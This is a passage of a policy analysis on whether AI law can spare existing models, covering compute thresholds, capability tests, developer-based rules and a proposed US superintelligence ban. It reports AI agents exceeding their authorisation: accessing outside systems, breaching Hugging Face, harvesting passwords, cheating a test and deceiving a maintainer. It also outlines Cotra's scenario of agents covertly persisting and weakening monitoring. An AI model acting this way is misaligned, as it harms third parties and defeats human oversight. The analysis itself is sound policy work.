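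Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each time, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which suggests that such events are rare. However, the search relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases. The missed case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which was much weaker than Mythos at cyberattacks, so this kind of behaviour did not begin with the most capable models.

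### How close the incidents came to a loss of control

None of these events was a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and rebuilt the affected systems. The July agents showed a tendency to undermine human control, and their testers had given them the opportunity to do so. But the agents were only partly able to undermine it. They got past technical barriers but could not keep people from shutting them down, and mostly did not try.

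Cotra thinks the missing part may arrive soon. She judged the breach to be more than halfway between the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier and a full AI takeover. The next step, in her view, would be a group of agents that secretly keeps itself running inside an AI company. She wrote in August 2026 that frontier agents would probably be able to do this within six months. She thinks the group could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over AI development. Her forecast is one investigator's judgment, and each stage after the next step is more speculative than the one before. Her scenario also partly supports premise 1, because more capable models do the decisive damage in it. But existing models could start the process, and the company's safeguards might no longer work by the time the more capable ones arrived.

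*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a Persuasion article by Jerry Kaplan, takes nearly the opposite view of the same event. Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and is not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced attacks. The model did so and reported its results, but did not set goals of its own. Kaplan sees no persuasive evidence that computers will ever have goals independent of their instructions. He argues that if someone orders an AI to do terrible things, that person is at fault.

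Jerry Kaplan was writing the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, and the fuller account published in August fits his description less well. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and passwords for the group. Some noted that their actions were probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to join in. Kaplan is right that nothing in the record shows a wish to escape or to rule, and OpenAI itself traces much of the behaviour to agents trying to cheat on a very hard test. But nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face, and attacking outsiders to get a better score does as much damage as attacking them out of ambition.

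His essay also gives less support to restricting only future systems than its title suggests. He rejects a ban on superintelligence, but he wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems now emerging, and he wants rules on what people may do with AI.

### Weaknesses found by unreleased models

The clearest evidence that an unreleased model can be dangerous came on 5 December, in a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps passwords, payments and private messages secret, and it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they existed long before the models did.

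The companies told the US government about their findings and are withholding their methods. They wrote that the findings were not "an immediate threat to the public" and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the wording as a strong sign that cryptography was not about to collapse. But the companies were worried enough to bring their own switch to the new standards forward by years, to the first half of 2027.

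Anthropic had announced smaller findings in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on every day. The companies have not published the dates of their discoveries, so the interval between the two announcements doesn't show how fast the models improved.

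The December findings are strong evidence against the claim that danger lies only in systems nobody has built. They are weaker evidence against premise 1 as stated, because the models responsible may well be more capable than any on the market. A future-only rule that took effect only at release would not cover these models, even though someone who stole one, or an employee who misused one, might be able to repeat the discovery.

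The companies said they were also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models, to prevent them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They presumably think current products could give some help.

### The absence of a catastrophe so far

The simplest reply to this evidence is that the harm has been far smaller than a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died in the July incidents. Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI reports that its customers lost none. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI noted that the public launch of GPT-5.5, which matched the early version of Mythos Preview in cyber abilities, had not led to a disaster. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups do use AI in real attacks, but that so far it has only assisted them.

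This record is good evidence about models that millions of people have used for months. If GPT-5.5 made catastrophic attacks easy, someone would probably have carried one out. The record is much weaker evidence about Mythos 5 without its safeguards or OpenAI's research model, because very few people have had access to them. It is also partly due to luck. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the malicious code.

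Defenders can use the same models, which is another reason to doubt that current systems will cause a catastrophe. Jerry Kaplan suspected that Mythos had found fewer distinct flaws than the thousands credited to it, and argued that a system able to find them could probably repair them nearly as fast. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, responded to the breach of his own company by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If they are right, restricting current models could make people less safe.

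The danger depends largely on how quickly organisations install software fixes. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a hospital may run the old version for years, and an attacker needs only one system that nobody has updated. Defenders therefore benefit most if they get a strong model before attackers do, and Project Glasswing was meant to give them that head start. The head start is temporary; OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those of its July agents. A model that is harmless today because few people can use it may become dangerous once more people can, even if the model itself does not change.

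### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed position

Both companies revised their views on regulation during 2026, citing what their existing models could do. Anthropic had supported disclosure laws such as SB 53, but in June it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and pointed to the thousands of serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It now wanted developers to test frontier models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Independent evaluators would review the results. The government would be able to block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue and increased for repeated violations.

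In an essay published alongside the proposal, Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should have gone further. He compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". A government can reverse only a release that has already happened, so Amodei was asking for a power to take existing products off the market.

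Anthropic would apply these rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Axios expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The exemption for smaller companies weakens the first accusation, since most newcomers would have no new duties. But the accusation keeps some force, because a company would come under the rules once it grew large enough to challenge Anthropic.

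OpenAI changed its position more gradually. In 2023 and 2025 its leaders had asked governments to spare most of the technology then available. The company's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, called for a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The evaluation would be compulsory, but the agency could only recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

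The Hugging Face breach and the Astra model followed. On 9 September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he also endorsed four California bills and wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. One of the four concerns companion chatbots for children and teenagers, which are ordinary current products. He went beyond the June blueprint in wanting governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for governments to be able to block a release.

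Lehane kept part of the older argument. He wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", which places one of the most feared routes to catastrophe in the future. He wanted to spare startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, and he warned against turning safety rules into a policy against open-weight models. But neither company now asks governments to exempt a model because it already exists. Both want governments to exempt systems well below the frontier and to regulate the companies' own most capable products.

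## Where the law can draw the line between present and future systems

Premise 2 is that the law can distinguish dangerous future systems from those already in use. Legislators therefore need a criterion that officials can measure. They can set a threshold for the compute used to train a model, the model's capabilities, or the size of its developer. The main frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States all start with compute.

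### What four frontier laws cover

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI "with systemic risk", a class that includes systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure as California, and the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical".

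| Law | Compute line | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Any provider of a model with systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

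The state laws apply only to foundation models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A program that only reads mammograms is therefore not covered, however much compute its developer used. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law. A hospital that builds a booking assistant on Claude therefore has nothing to file under that law. In these respects, the laws already exclude most AI software.

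But the states' compute threshold does not depend on when a developer built the model. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, a version that preceded the final act, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This covers a large developer that keeps an old frontier model on sale, because it is still operating the model.

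Companies seldom publish their training compute, so determining which models each law covers takes some guesswork. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵, was above the European threshold and below the American one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still counted "only a handful" of models above 10²⁶ when Illinois acted.

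On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In the online discussion that followed, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above that level, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, were below it. He had earlier estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models and now considered a quarter of that, about 7.5 × 10²⁵. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest models exceed the compute thresholds in all four laws, but several models that were among the best available earlier in the year exceed only the European threshold.

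Laws can also set a threshold for the events that a developer must report. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The Illinois text sets a high threshold. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

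### Why a fixed compute line covers more models each year

Kumar and Manning forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. These totals count every model released by then, including older ones.

Kumar and Manning's forecast starts with how much compute the world will devote to AI. Epoch AI's database of notable models implied growth of 6.3 times a year between 2017 and 2023, while another forecaster expected 3.4 times. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a rate of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided the training compute among models of different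 sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training compute. A simulation added models to each size band until the band's compute ran out, and they ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

When Kumar and Manning ran the same simulation for 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell within its 90% range. That is only mildly reassuring, because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The database also leaves out obscure models, which would make the forecast too low. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, which suggests an error in the other direction. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, well over a handful.

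The number of models above the line also differs from the number the EU will regulate. Developers will never offer some of these models in Europe, and Kumar and Manning note that the Act may not apply to models placed on the market before its duties began in August 2025. But the Act could also cover companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast doesn't count.

Even with these doubts, the trend is a problem for a rule meant to cover only future systems. Suppose a legislature set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the European one, because few existing models had passed it. On the median forecast, 165 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. About half of them will have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a hundredth of the compute of the three largest models, which will each exceed 10²⁸. Many of these smaller models would probably be ordinary commercial products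 by then, and the rule would cover them because its threshold had stayed fixed while the industry grew.

One remedy is to raise the line as models grow. Kumar and Manning also modelled a rule covering any new model within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far. Their median projection stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing around that number. But to tell whether the rule covers its model, a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' largest training runs, which they often keep secret.

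A moving line also assumes that danger depends on how far a model is behind the frontier. That may be roughly true of cyberattacks, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair flaws. The assumption is much less plausible for biological weapons. A model that can guide a novice through making one is no safer after better models arrive, yet a moving line would eventually exempt new models with the same ability.

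### Why the same line can miss dangerous models

Kaplan's disclosure points to the opposite error, because less than a year after SB 53 took effect, a developer advanced the frontier with models that the law's compute test leaves out. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers build more capable models with the same compute.

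*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At this rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. If a legislature set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP to leave a wide margin below a dangerous capability that now needs 10²⁶, the whole margin would disappear in a little over 15 months.

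The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same fall would take about 25 months. The gains may also be smaller for smaller training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new design makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 10% more efficient. A developer that tried to reproduce a frontier model's abilities with far less compute would then lose part of the benefit. The margin would still shrink, but it could last longer than the simple calculation implies.

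Nesov estimates that the original Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If both estimates are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ FLOP, right at the American threshold. A small further improvement in efficiency would put its successor below the threshold.

A compute threshold can cover ordinary models and miss capable ones at the same time. By the end of 2028, the European threshold could cover more than 150 models, many of them unremarkable, while someone trains a model below it that is as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. No single threshold can fix both errors, because raising it would exempt more ordinary products but miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

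Governments can revise their thresholds, some more easily than others. The EU AI Office can move its threshold up or down, according to Kumar and Manning. In California, amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The Department of Technology instead makes annual recommendations to the legislature, which has to pass a new law to adopt them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but says its value will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier". An annual review followed by a year of legislation is slow when a capability first seen in systems above the threshold can appear in systems below it 15 months later.

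### Drawing the line at what a model can do

A capability threshold applies to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of the resources used to train it. It would cover a small, efficient model that could help with a weapon, but not a large, harmless one. It also seems like the natural way to write a rule that covers only future systems, since legislators could set the threshold just above what existing models can do. Bills against superintelligence use a version of it when they list precursor traits, abilities that a law treats as steps towards superintelligence.

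Developers already use such thresholds in their own safety plans. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use a biological weapon. A developer could test for this ability by asking novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate.

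A general score would be harder to write into law. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. One more point on a benchmark might reflect a large improvement at one end of the scale and a trivial one at the other. Anthropic's internal index rates Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4, but nobody can say how much more dangerous a model at 190 would be, or whether 190 leaves a comfortable margin. A test of a specific ability, like the one with novices, avoids much of this difficulty because it measures something legislators want to prevent. However, it costs more to run, and each new kind of danger needs a new test.

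The larger problem with capability tests is that nobody can test a model before it exists. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can determine, before it begins to train or deploy a model, that the law will apply to it, as well as how simple the definition is and whether outsiders can verify it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Capability tests do badly on all three criteria. A developer can calculate the compute budget of a planned training run in advance, and an inspector can check that budget against the developer's chips.

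Finding out that a model is dangerous only after it is built creates practical problems. By the time a test reveals the danger, the model's weights are on the company's servers, where a thief could copy them, and employees may already be using the model for research. Testing can also do damage, as it did in July, when agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face and the software maintainer. And if legal duties begin only when a test finds a dangerous ability, a developer that tests carelessly has fewer duties than one that tests thoroughly.

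Developers could test a model at intervals during training, or try to predict its abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts and compresses text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Laboratories would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

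Figures from Radar Digital's report illustrate the gap between pretraining loss and capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model, but o3, which was trained to reason through problems, scored 149 on Anthropic's index to GPT-4.5's 137. The scores come from different test set-ups, so small differences mean little. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, yet measured capability has not sped up to match. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

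Legislators can combine a compute threshold with capability tests. Kumar and Manning cite an argument by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that compute works best as a first filter, which picks out models for closer scrutiny. Developers above the threshold would have to run capability tests, and the results would determine their other duties. Developers would know before training whether they had to test a model, and a large but harmless model would avoid the strictest duties. This approach would still miss efficient models trained with less compute than the threshold.

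### How an existing model can cross a capability line

Lawmakers who exempt existing models from a rule assume that those models' capabilities will stay roughly the same. Developers can make a model more capable in three ways without repeating its pretraining, and two of them don't change its weights.

First, further training can make an existing model more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic released the model informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet in October 2024 as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an exemption based on product names would have covered it too.

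Tools can also make a model more capable. Scaffolding, the software around a model, can let it run programs, read the results, correct its mistakes, keep notes over several days and share work among many copies of itself. A model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry one out once someone connects it to the right programs.

The third is extra computing time, which lets a model reason for longer or try again. Repeated attempts matter most when success is easy to recognise. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated takeover of a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A real defender might notice the first failure and block the rest, so this figure overstates the danger in many cases. But a capability rule would still have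 to specify how many attempts count, because the same model may fail a test when allowed one attempt and pass it when allowed five.

Illinois law counts the compute used in the original training run together with any used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law firm Davis Polk reads the New York and California laws the same way. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning. Giving a model tools or extra computing time adds nothing to the count.

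Counting computing power can also miss people who modify someone else's model. SB 53, as the California Department of Technology quotes it, defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power to train the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight frontier model and spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards has used almost no computing power. Kumar and Manning think the EU's rules could apply to some companies that modify a model, even if they only add software around it.

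A simple definition would treat a model as the same model until its weights change. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, times one of its restrictions from the last change of weights. Whether weights have changed is easier to check than whether a change is "substantial", but this definition misses capabilities gained through new tools or extra computing time. The only way to catch those gains is to keep testing models that are already on sale. A legislature that wants an accurate capability line therefore has to require at least periodic testing of current software, which supporters of the argument want to leave alone.

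### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, instead proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models. It suggests that the rules might apply to a company that spends about $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Financial regulation often works this way, with duties that apply to a bank as a whole.

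Their case rests partly on the weakness of compute thresholds. The size of a training run is a less reliable guide to what a model can do once developers get large gains from reinforcement learning and from extra computing when the model is used. They also argue that much of the danger depends on how a company behaves. Whether a thief can steal a model, or an internal agent can misuse its access, depends on the company's security and supervision at least as much as on the model. A high spending threshold also exempts startups, universities and hobbyists without anyone having to measure their models.

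Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the argument. A rule of this kind would cover Anthropic whether a given Claude model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 2 × 10²⁶. It would also cover unreleased models, including those that found the cryptographic weaknesses. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the contributor list in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), but that is little reason to distrust his proposal, since it would put duties on that company.

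SB 53 sets its threshold by revenue in the previous calendar year, so a laboratory could raise billions from investors, sell nothing and stay below the $500 million line while it trained a very dangerous model. Spending is a better guide to what a company is building, though accountants can disagree about what counts as AI research. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original RAISE Act used a version of a spending test, covering developers whose total compute bill had passed $100 million, with over $5 million of it going to one frontier model, but that the state replaced this with California's revenue figure. The state laws also count the revenue of affiliates, to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting themselves up.

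Small developers pose a harder problem. The efficiency gains that bring a capability below a compute threshold also make it cheaper, and distillation can lower the cost further. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, New York's original law explicitly covered models distilled from larger ones at a cost above $5 million, while California's does not mention them. In the findings of another Illinois bill, the state's General Assembly wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, "and additional legislation may be needed at that time". Supporters of a developer test can answer that large companies will usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives governments some warning. On the estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that cost $1 billion in training compute would cost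 about $28 million two years later, if chip prices stayed the same. Governments would have to pass a law within roughly that period.

A developer test also does little to separate present systems from future ones. It would put duties on the companies behind the best-known chatbots, including for products they have sold for years, and exempt every future model made by a company below the threshold. It suits people who mainly worry about the burden on small firms and researchers, but not those who want to leave all current software alone.

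Some recent proposals combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. SB 27 would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a spending condition like this, the growing number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP matters much less, because most of their developers would be too small to be covered. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, as complaining that a draft federal bill with a 10²⁵ threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That would be a fair prediction if compute were the only test. But the proposal Anthropic published in June also required large AI revenue or research spending, and if the draft keeps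 that condition, a startup would have to become a very large company before the bill applied to it.

California's government is considering a wider scope. On 18 November 2026 it released recommendations for baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature applied the standards to literally all AI companies, small developers would no longer fall outside the rules, and a two-person company would need an outside tester before it could release a harmless model.

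## What bans on superintelligence would do to existing models

Whether a ban on superintelligence would leave today's chatbots, coding agents and open-weight models alone depends on how it defines superintelligence and what else it bans to prevent it. Nobody sells a superintelligence yet, so such a ban seems to avoid the problem of deciding which existing products to prohibit. Legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills for such a ban in September 2026, and researchers had drafted an international treaty the year before.

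### The definition in the American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

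The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had started with a broader definition. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. They announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra did match a person's broad abilities, the early wording might have covered it on the day it went on sale. Including easily modified systems would have widened the ban further, since users can often make a model more capable by connecting it to new tools.

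The September bill covers only systems that exceed human performance, so it is less likely to cover current products. But it's still unclear which humans count. A frontier chatbot probably knows more chemistry than almost anyone who isn't a chemist, and more law than almost anyone who isn't a lawyer. It might already outperform an average adult at most written tasks, though it would lose to the best specialist in each field at many of them. A court would also have to decide which tasks to count and in what proportion, because the model would compare better with people on exam questions than on month-long projects.

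The test about disempowering humanity would restrict existing products much less. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could not stop people from shutting them down, so they were a long way from meeting it. If the bill contained only this test, every chatbot and coding agent now on sale would very likely remain legal.

### Precursor traits

The bill goes further than banning superintelligence. It also bans systems with what it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that this part of the bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories have already built. Under the clause he describes, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the traits, and deployment includes a company's internal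 use. According to Schlangen and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the traits include the capacity to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Schlangen's main evidence is a press release about the bill, in which its sponsors wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen concedes that people could argue about whether a given speed-up is "great", but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. If the sponsors describe current models correctly, their bill bans those models.

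The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Schlangen. Claude Mythos Preview turned software flaws into working attacks, and Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, which is deception in the ordinary sense. A coding agent that can rewrite the software around it arguably modifies its own functions. The clause may also cover narrow programs. The drug-discovery system that proposed known chemical weapons could not hold a conversation, yet it plainly helped with weapon design. If one trait is enough for the clause to apply, a pharmaceutical company could breach it by owning such a program.

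Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters in September, before Schlangen wrote, that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He is right that the pause would not cover all systems, because it applies only above a certain amount of training compute. But his answer doesn't address the precursor clause, and Schlangen's description of that clause mentions no such limit.

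Supporters could also argue that Schlangen reads the list too broadly. The trait he relies on most is the capacity to automate or accelerate "the process of artificial intelligence research and development". A judge might decide that a model automates the process only if it can do all of it, from choosing a research question to testing the finished system. Current models need people for some of that work. But the trait also covers models that can "greatly accelerate" the process, and those words are harder to read narrowly. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

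It's also possible that the sponsors want the clause to cover some current models. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the July incidents as proof that companies are losing control of their technology, and quotes Casar as saying that Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". Someone who believes such systems already exist would not object to the ban applying to them. However, in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar defined superintelligence as AI so powerful that "it goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". No product on sale fits that description. A voter who heard only the interview would expect the bill to leave ChatGPT alone, but the bill's list of traits does not guarantee that.

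The sponsors' early summary suggests a compromise. The new federal agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and would reserve destruction for superintelligence itself. A company could then keep its chatbot by removing the banned ability, but this would be difficult. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but the knowledge usually stays in the weights, and the same knowledge helps programmers find and repair flaws. A reliable refusal might be enough if the law covers only what a product does for its customers, but if it covers what the model is capable of doing, the company might have to damage its coding agent to comply.

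### The pause, the charters and the penalties

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

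The compute threshold is the same as the European Union's, and about 30 public models had already passed it by April 2025. A pause on development does not by itself take these models off the market, so people could keep using them, but they might stop getting updates. If a court treated fine-tuning as development, a company could not retrain a large model to improve its coding or correct a safety problem. It would have to rely on filters and other software around the model. Legislators could avoid this by allowing changes that make a model safer without making it more capable, though companies and officials would sometimes disagree about which changes qualify.

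The charter requirement would affect existing products more directly, because it applies to companies that sell advanced AI as well as those that build it. Once the pause ended, a company would need permission to keep offering a chatbot from 2025. That makes the charter a licence, which is much stricter than SB 53's reporting requirement.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary adds a "corporate death penalty", which the news site MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A laboratory that had read METR's estimate and kept using its models for research would struggle to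 claim that it didn't know of the risk.

The bill would cause the most trouble for open-weight models, because it bans possession and users hold their own copies. If such a model can help someone hack into a computer, a student who keeps it on a laptop possesses a banned system. Prosecutors would probably not pursue the student, but universities and companies tend to delete things their lawyers think may be a crime to own, so the clause could restrict open-weight models even if no case went to trial.

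Cappelletti writes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to confront superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The bill is relevant here mainly because it shows how a law aimed at a future system can end up covering existing ones, even when one of its sponsors says he doesn't want to stop all AI.

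### A narrower ban on self-improvement

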